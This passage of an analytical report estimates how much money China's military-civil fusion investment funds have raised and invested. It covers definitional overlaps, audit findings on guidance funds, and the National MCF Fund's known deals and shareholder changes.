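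Some funds fit two of the CSIS categories. Global Venturing's *Casic starts RMB1bn fund* reports that the missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation and Beijing's science commission launched a 1 billion yuan fund for civil-military integration in the city. It could count as a company fund or a local one, so two compilers who divided the work by category might both include it.

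### Funds without the MCF label

All these totals depend on the MCF label, whose use has changed over time. Lim counted about 150 central policy documents on MCF from 2013 to 2020. The yearly number jumped in 2017 and 2018 and then fell sharply. In the boom years, local firms used the label opportunistically, and in December 2017 the party commission in charge of MCF issued a notice to regulate activities carried out in its name. Since then the phrase has dropped out of major planning documents, including the 14th Five-Year Plan. A search for "military-civil fusion" may therefore overcount funds from 2017 and undercount those from 2026.

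Guangzhou announced an aerospace industry fund on 13 May 2026 with a target of 20 billion yuan, according to Guangzhou Daily, twice the size of Sichuan's or Shaanxi's MCF fund. The money is to come from the city budget, other government funds and financial institutions. It will go to materials, core components, aircraft, space launches, air tourism and drone deliveries. Much of this is dual-use technology, but the announcement does not mention MCF. The newspaper calls the 20 billion the "total size" (总规模) in one paragraph and the "target total size" (目标总规模) in another, so quoting only the first would misreport a target as the fund's actual size.

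An aerospace fund in Jinan, the capital of Shandong, registered in June 2025 with 205 million yuan, according to Haibao News' *Central State-Owned Investment Institution Makes First-Time Investment in Jinan's Aerospace Industry* (2025). Guangzhou's fund has an announced size almost a hundred times larger, but Jinan's figure comes from a completed registration.

Funds for "strategic emerging industries" are broader still, because this official category covers advanced technology in general, much of it with no military use. Jiemian News' *Guangdong launches 100 billion yuan strategic industry investment fund* gives a planned size of 100 billion yuan and a first-phase registered capital of 50 billion. The provincial fund will invest through parent funds and sub-funds, and Guangzhou, a city in Guangdong, wants money from other government funds, so the provincial and city funds could overlap.

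The central government has a similar fund. According to Ren's *Fund for SOEs in place to spur innovation* (2025), the agency that supervises central state firms launched it in October 2025, and China Reform Holdings, a state investment company, manages it. Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily's *The 51 billion central enterprise battle for new industries special fund* (2025) puts its initial size at 51 billion yuan, of which China Reform Holdings plans to contribute 15 billion. The fund's initial size matches the register's figure for phase one of the National MCF Fund by coincidence.

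Some older funds fall between the labelled and unlabelled ones, including Tianjin's intelligent manufacturing fund and a Henan innovation fund that has MCF projects as one of several purposes. Yicai Global's *Henan Province Sets Up USD150 Million Innovation Fund for Entrepreneurs* gives the Henan fund's first phase as 1 billion yuan, including 300 million from the province. Tianjin also planned 100 billion yuan in funds for artificial intelligence. The city's announcement does not label them as MCF, although AI is a standard example of dual-use technology.

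The next table adds up the announced sizes of the local funds named so far, leaving out Foshan, under wider and wider definitions. It therefore shows how the total changes with the definition, not how much money the funds have.

| Definition | Funds added at this step (billion yuan) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| MCF is in the fund's name or main purpose | Sichuan 10, Shaanxi 10, Chengdu 5, Shanghai 4, Mianyang 2, Xi'an 1.5 | 32.5 |
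| MCF is one of several purposes | Tianjin manufacturing 10, Henan 1 | 43.5 |
| Aerospace, without the label | Guangzhou 20, Jinan 0.2 | 63.7 |
| Broad technology funds, without the label | Guangdong 100, Tianjin AI 100 | 263.7 |

The total under the widest definition is eight times the total under the narrowest, and two funds account for most of the difference. The third row is probably closest to what most readers mean by money for dual-use technology. But it counts all of Guangzhou's fund as dual-use, including air tourism, and excludes whatever Guangdong's general fund will spend on drones and chips.

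## How much has been raised and invested

The 1,741 Chinese guidance funds operating in the first quarter of 2020 had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of their combined target of 11 trillion. Luong and colleagues cite these figures from Zero2IPO, a Chinese market research firm. They cover every kind of guidance fund, and there is no separate total for MCF funds.

Part of this gap exists because most of the funds were less than five years old and still raising money. For example, a fund that plans to raise 10 billion yuan in three phases may be on schedule after completing a first phase of 4 billion, even though it has raised only 40 percent of its target.

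The 43 percent figure is also a poor guide to a typical fund, because large funds weigh more in the total. If a national fund had raised 60 billion of its 100 billion yuan target, and nine city funds had each raised 2 billion of 10 billion, the ten together would have raised 78 billion of 190 billion, or 41 percent, even though nine of them had raised only 20 percent. The 4.76 trillion may also include some money twice, since guidance funds invest in one another.

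### What the auditors found

To explain the shortfall, Luong and colleagues read hundreds of Chinese documents, mostly from 2014 to 2020, including policies, audits, interviews and blogs. The audits are the most useful for judging the funds' capital because auditors could see accounts that outsiders can't.

In 2016 the National Audit Office looked at 235 government investment funds in 16 provinces. In the translation that Luong and colleagues quote, "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital". Read literally, this means about 35 of the 235 funds had attracted any outside money. But "funds in place" is also a common translation of 到位资金, which means money paid in, so the auditors may have meant that outside investors supplied 15 percent of the money. Either result is very poor for funds that usually aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of their capital from outside.

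In a 2018 spot check, auditors found that one in six provincial venture capital guidance funds had never made an outside investment. This is limited evidence about MCF funds, because venture capital funds made up 31 percent of all guidance funds in mid-2019 but only 8 percent of the combined fundraising target.

Local audits show that money paid out by a fund does not always serve the fund's purpose. Shandong's auditors reported in 2016 that almost 2 billion yuan of guidance fund money had gone into loans, asset management products and similar uses. In Zhejiang, the manager of a county sub-fund spent 91 million yuan on shares that were already trading on an over-the-counter market. In Dalian, a north-eastern port city, a sub-fund backed 15 projects, of which 11 fell short of expectations and 8 were in court when the fund withdrew. A total for invested capital could include all of this money.

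### The case for the funds

Luong and colleagues still think guidance funds are very likely better than the grants and direct state ownership that China might otherwise use. Some well-run funds raise and invest large amounts, and many have replaced officials with professional managers. Funds have also relaxed the rules that made their money hard to spend. Local funds generally had to invest 70 percent of their money locally a few years before 2017, but by 2017 many had to invest only 50 percent locally and some only 40 percent.

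One success comes from Weifang, a city in Shandong, where a local company called Shengrui Transmission had developed an eight-speed gearbox but could not afford to mass-produce it. The city set up a fund for the project, and the fund provided 13.2 million yuan as equity and 100 million as debt. This account comes from the director of the city's finance bureau, who had an obvious interest in presenting it well. It is also a slightly unusual success for an investment fund, since 88 percent of the money was debt.

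The central government has tried to close the gap between funds' targets and the money they raise. In 2020 the Finance Ministry tightened its rules on funds that sit idle or raise less than the agreed minimum, and the General Office's 2025 rules generally tie managers' fees at new funds to paid-in or invested capital. These rules could push the share of the target raised above 43 percent without bringing in more money. If officials closed funds with no capital and combined targets of 1 trillion yuan, the same 4.76 trillion would be 48 percent of the remaining target.

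### Applying the ratio to MCF funds

It is tempting to apply the 43 percent to MCF funds. The CSIS total of $73 billion would then correspond to about $32 billion actually raised. The argument has four premises:

1. Guidance funds had raised 43 percent of their combined target by early 2020.
2. MCF funds are guidance funds.
3. The published sizes of MCF funds are targets.
4. MCF funds are about as good at raising money as other guidance funds.

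The Zero2IPO data support the 43 percent figure, with the reservations above. But not all MCF funds are guidance funds. Companies created 13 of the 42 funds that CSIS counted, and a fund created by a company may have no government sponsor.

The published size of phase one of the National MCF Fund, 56 or 51 billion yuan, is registered capital rather than a target. The fund has already found investors for this amount, so taking 43 percent of it would wrongly deduct money for a failure to find them. Some shareholders may still not pay, but the guidance fund data don't show how often that happens.

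The hardest premise to judge is that MCF funds raise money as well as other funds do, because Luong and colleagues did not measure MCF funds separately. National funds with defence companies as shareholders may well do better. Luong and colleagues quote a former senior official who explains that state investors like guidance funds because they bear little political responsibility for losses. Defence companies have the same protection and can also hope the fund will invest in their own subsidiaries.

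Local MCF funds have fewer of these advantages. Most of the known ones date from 2016 to 2018, when local officials were copying one another's funds. Many local governments then ran short of money. One fund manager told the *China Economic Times* in 2018 that his firm had signed a contract to manage a 10 billion yuan guidance fund, but the deal collapsed because the government couldn't afford it.

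The 43 percent figure is therefore most useful for local funds whose published sizes are targets. Applying it to the 32.5 billion yuan in undisputed local MCF funds gives about 14 billion yuan. This is a rough guess, since some of the 32.5 billion may be more than a target, and six funds are too few for a reliable average.

### A shareholder leaves the national fund

Even the national fund has lost some of its promised capital. The evidence is in *Non-Public Issuance of Domestic Shares Under General Mandate* (2023), an announcement by AviChina, a Hong Kong-listed aircraft maker that AVIC controls. The fund had 30 shareholders when it agreed to buy AviChina shares in May 2023. The Finance Ministry held 15.6863 percent, and no other shareholder held more than 10 percent.

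A fall in registered capital largely explains why the fund's own filings give 56 billion yuan and the company register gives 51 billion. The ministry promised 8 billion yuan, and its 15.6863 percent stake implies a total of 51 billion. If its contribution was unchanged, the registered capital had therefore fallen by May 2023. The number of shareholders also fell, from 31 to 30, which suggests that one with a 5 billion yuan stake left. That was very likely Beijing Zhongwang, since The Wire China still listed the other two shareholders with stakes of that size, AVIC and CETC, in 2024.

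The fund thus lost 9 percent of its promised capital in less than five years. This is much less than the 57 percent shortfall for guidance funds as a whole, but the two figures are not directly comparable because some of the capital still promised to the fund may not have been paid. It is also unclear whether Zhongwang had paid any of its 5 billion yuan before it left.

### What the national fund has bought

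The Wire China reported in September 2024 that the National MCF Fund had invested in more than 150 listed and private companies, and that 99 of those investments were still active. The fund has therefore probably exited about a third of these investments. The figures come from WireScreen, a data company that tracks Chinese firms, and don't include how much the fund paid.

The amounts invested have to come from individual deals. In June 2019, the fund paid 499,999,995 yuan in cash for new shares in Chujiang New Materials, according to its disclosure that month. In the AviChina deal, it agreed to pay 999,998,848 yuan. AviChina's *2023 Interim Report* confirms that the fund became a shareholder and that the company received the money by the end of June 2023.

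The fund also agreed to put 1 billion yuan into Liaoning Zhongwang, an aluminium producer, according to 阿思达克's *忠旺(01333.HK)附属引资三基金 共涉30亿人币*. Whether that deal went through is unconfirmed. The price of the fund's stake in 杰赛科技, another listed company, is also unknown.

| Company | Amount (million yuan) | Stake | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chujiang New Materials | 500 | 6.84% | Completed in June 2019; the fund later sold some of the shares |
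| AviChina | 1,000 | 3.28% | Completed in the first half of 2023 |
| Liaoning Zhongwang | 1,000 | 3.45% | Agreed; completion unconfirmed |
| 杰赛科技 | Unknown | 8.96% | Held in September 2021 |

The fund has invested at least 1.5 billion yuan, the total of the two completed deals with known prices. This is a very low minimum, since it is 3 percent of the fund's 51 billion yuan and covers only 2 of more than 150 companies. Including Liaoning Zhongwang would raise the total to 2.5 billion yuan.

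We also can't estimate the total by multiplying the average price of these deals by the number of companies. The two completed deals average 750 million yuan, and 150 deals of that size would cost 112.5 billion, more than twice the fund's registered capital of 51 billion. If the fund had spent all 51 billion on 150 companies, the average would be 340 million. The deals with known prices are therefore probably larger than most, unless the fund has reinvested a great deal of money from sales. We would expect this, because large deals with listed companies are the easiest to find.

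### What the fund got back from Chujiang

The Chujiang investment is unusually well documented because the fund also had to publish its sales. Between 2 September and 30 December 2020 it sold 24.5 million of its 91.2 million shares, and its disclosure at the end of that year lists the number of shares sold and the average price for each day of selling. These daily sales add up to about 227 million yuan. The fund had paid 5.48 yuan per share and sold at an average of 9.24, for a profit of about 92 million yuan, or 69 percent, before taxes and fees.

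At the end of 2020, the fund's investment in Chujiang could correctly be given as 500 million yuan, the total it had spent; 366 million, the cost of the shares it still held; or 273 million, the total spent minus the proceeds from share sales. A cumulative total for all 150 companies would use the first measure, so it could be much higher than the amount still invested.

The fund said it sold the shares because it needed money. That may mean its shareholders had not yet paid in much of the 56 billion yuan, or that the fund had already committed what they had paid. But companies often give this reason for selling shares, so it is weak evidence of either.

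### Money that goes back to shareholders

AVIC and its financial arm promised 6 billion yuan to the national fund, which then paid 1 billion to AVIC's subsidiary AviChina. If AVIC has paid its share in full, a sixth of that money has gone back to its own group. The Liaoning Zhongwang deal would also have returned money to an investor's group if Beijing Zhongwang and Liaoning Zhongwang belong to the same one, as their shared name suggests. The fund's capital is therefore larger than the new money it brings to the defence industry.

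Investment in a company also doesn't guarantee that it will spend the money on new technology. AviChina planned to use all the proceeds as working capital, and it had 28.6 billion yuan in cash at the end of June 2023. An extra billion may have strengthened its finances, but nobody can trace it to a particular helicopter or research project. AviChina sold the shares at about the market price, so the payment was not a disguised grant.

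### Why the minimum is so low

The prices of most of the fund's investments are hard to find in public records. Stakes below 5 percent of a listed company don't require a disclosure like the one for Chujiang. The fund's AviChina stake is only 3.28 percent, but its price is public because AviChina announced the sale of new shares. Private companies generally publish much less than listed ones. The national fund also invests through sub-funds, as Tsuchiya notes, and the companies those sub-funds invest in may not list the national fund as a shareholder.

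The fund is also hard to trace because at least 18 listed companies have obscured its name in their shareholder reports. AviChina calls it the "National Industrial Investment Fund" in its 2023 announcement and gives the full name only in the list of definitions. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told The Wire China that the changes are probably meant to make such companies harder for the US government to detect. In November 2020, Washington had banned Americans from buying shares in 31 companies because it considered them contributors to MCF.

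Searching more exchange filings would raise the minimum considerably but would still miss the private companies and sub-funds. A complete total would require the fund's own accounts.

### Where provincial money has gone

Even less is known about what the local MCF funds have bought. Tsuchiya writes that Shanghai's fund invests directly and through sub-funds, and that its stated purposes are mainly local MCF projects, new uses for dual-use technology and the restructuring of companies. However, some of the fund's money went outside these purposes.

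In October 2026 the Shanghai fund left the China Insurance Investment Fund, according to 东方财富网's *中国保险投资基金增资至约1483亿 增资约22%* (2026). The insurance fund is a general investment partnership founded in 2016, and its registered business is equity investment management, with no mention of defence. At about the same time, a property insurer from the Ping An group joined, and the partners' total commitments rose from 121.9 billion to 148.3 billion yuan.

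The size of the Shanghai fund's stake is unknown. Even its whole first phase of 4 billion yuan would have given it only about 3 percent of the insurance fund and probably little influence over what the insurance fund bought. The Shanghai fund could correctly have reported this money as invested. Some of it may have reached dual-use companies, but it may equally have gone to businesses with no connection to defence. The Shanghai fund has now left, so it may have money to invest again, but the change of partners doesn't show how much it received or whether it made a profit.

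### The share going to AI

Tsuchiya lists AI among the fields in which local MCF funds invest, together with aerospace, advanced materials and quantum communication. This shows that some money goes to AI, but not how much. The national fund's known deals don't help in estimating the amount, because the three with known amounts involve a materials company, an aircraft maker and an aluminium producer. These three deals are not evidence that the fund avoids AI, since they leave about 150 other companies unaccounted for.

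Even a breakdown by sector might be misleading. If an aircraft maker spends part of an investment on AI for its drones, that spending would appear under aerospace. Conversely, money from an AI fund may go to companies that do little AI. Luong and colleagues quote a market research firm's complaint that many regions set up AI funds although they had few AI companies, and that some managers then chose projects that barely met the funds' rules.

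China also set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in 2025. It is not an MCF fund, but it is about the same size as the second phase of the National MCF Fund, which has a registered capital of 59.6 billion yuan. If, for illustration, that second phase put a tenth of its capital into AI, it would invest about 6 billion yuan, a tenth of the AI fund's size. This suggests that the MCF funds may not be the main source of state investment in Chinese AI, even though AI has obvious military uses.
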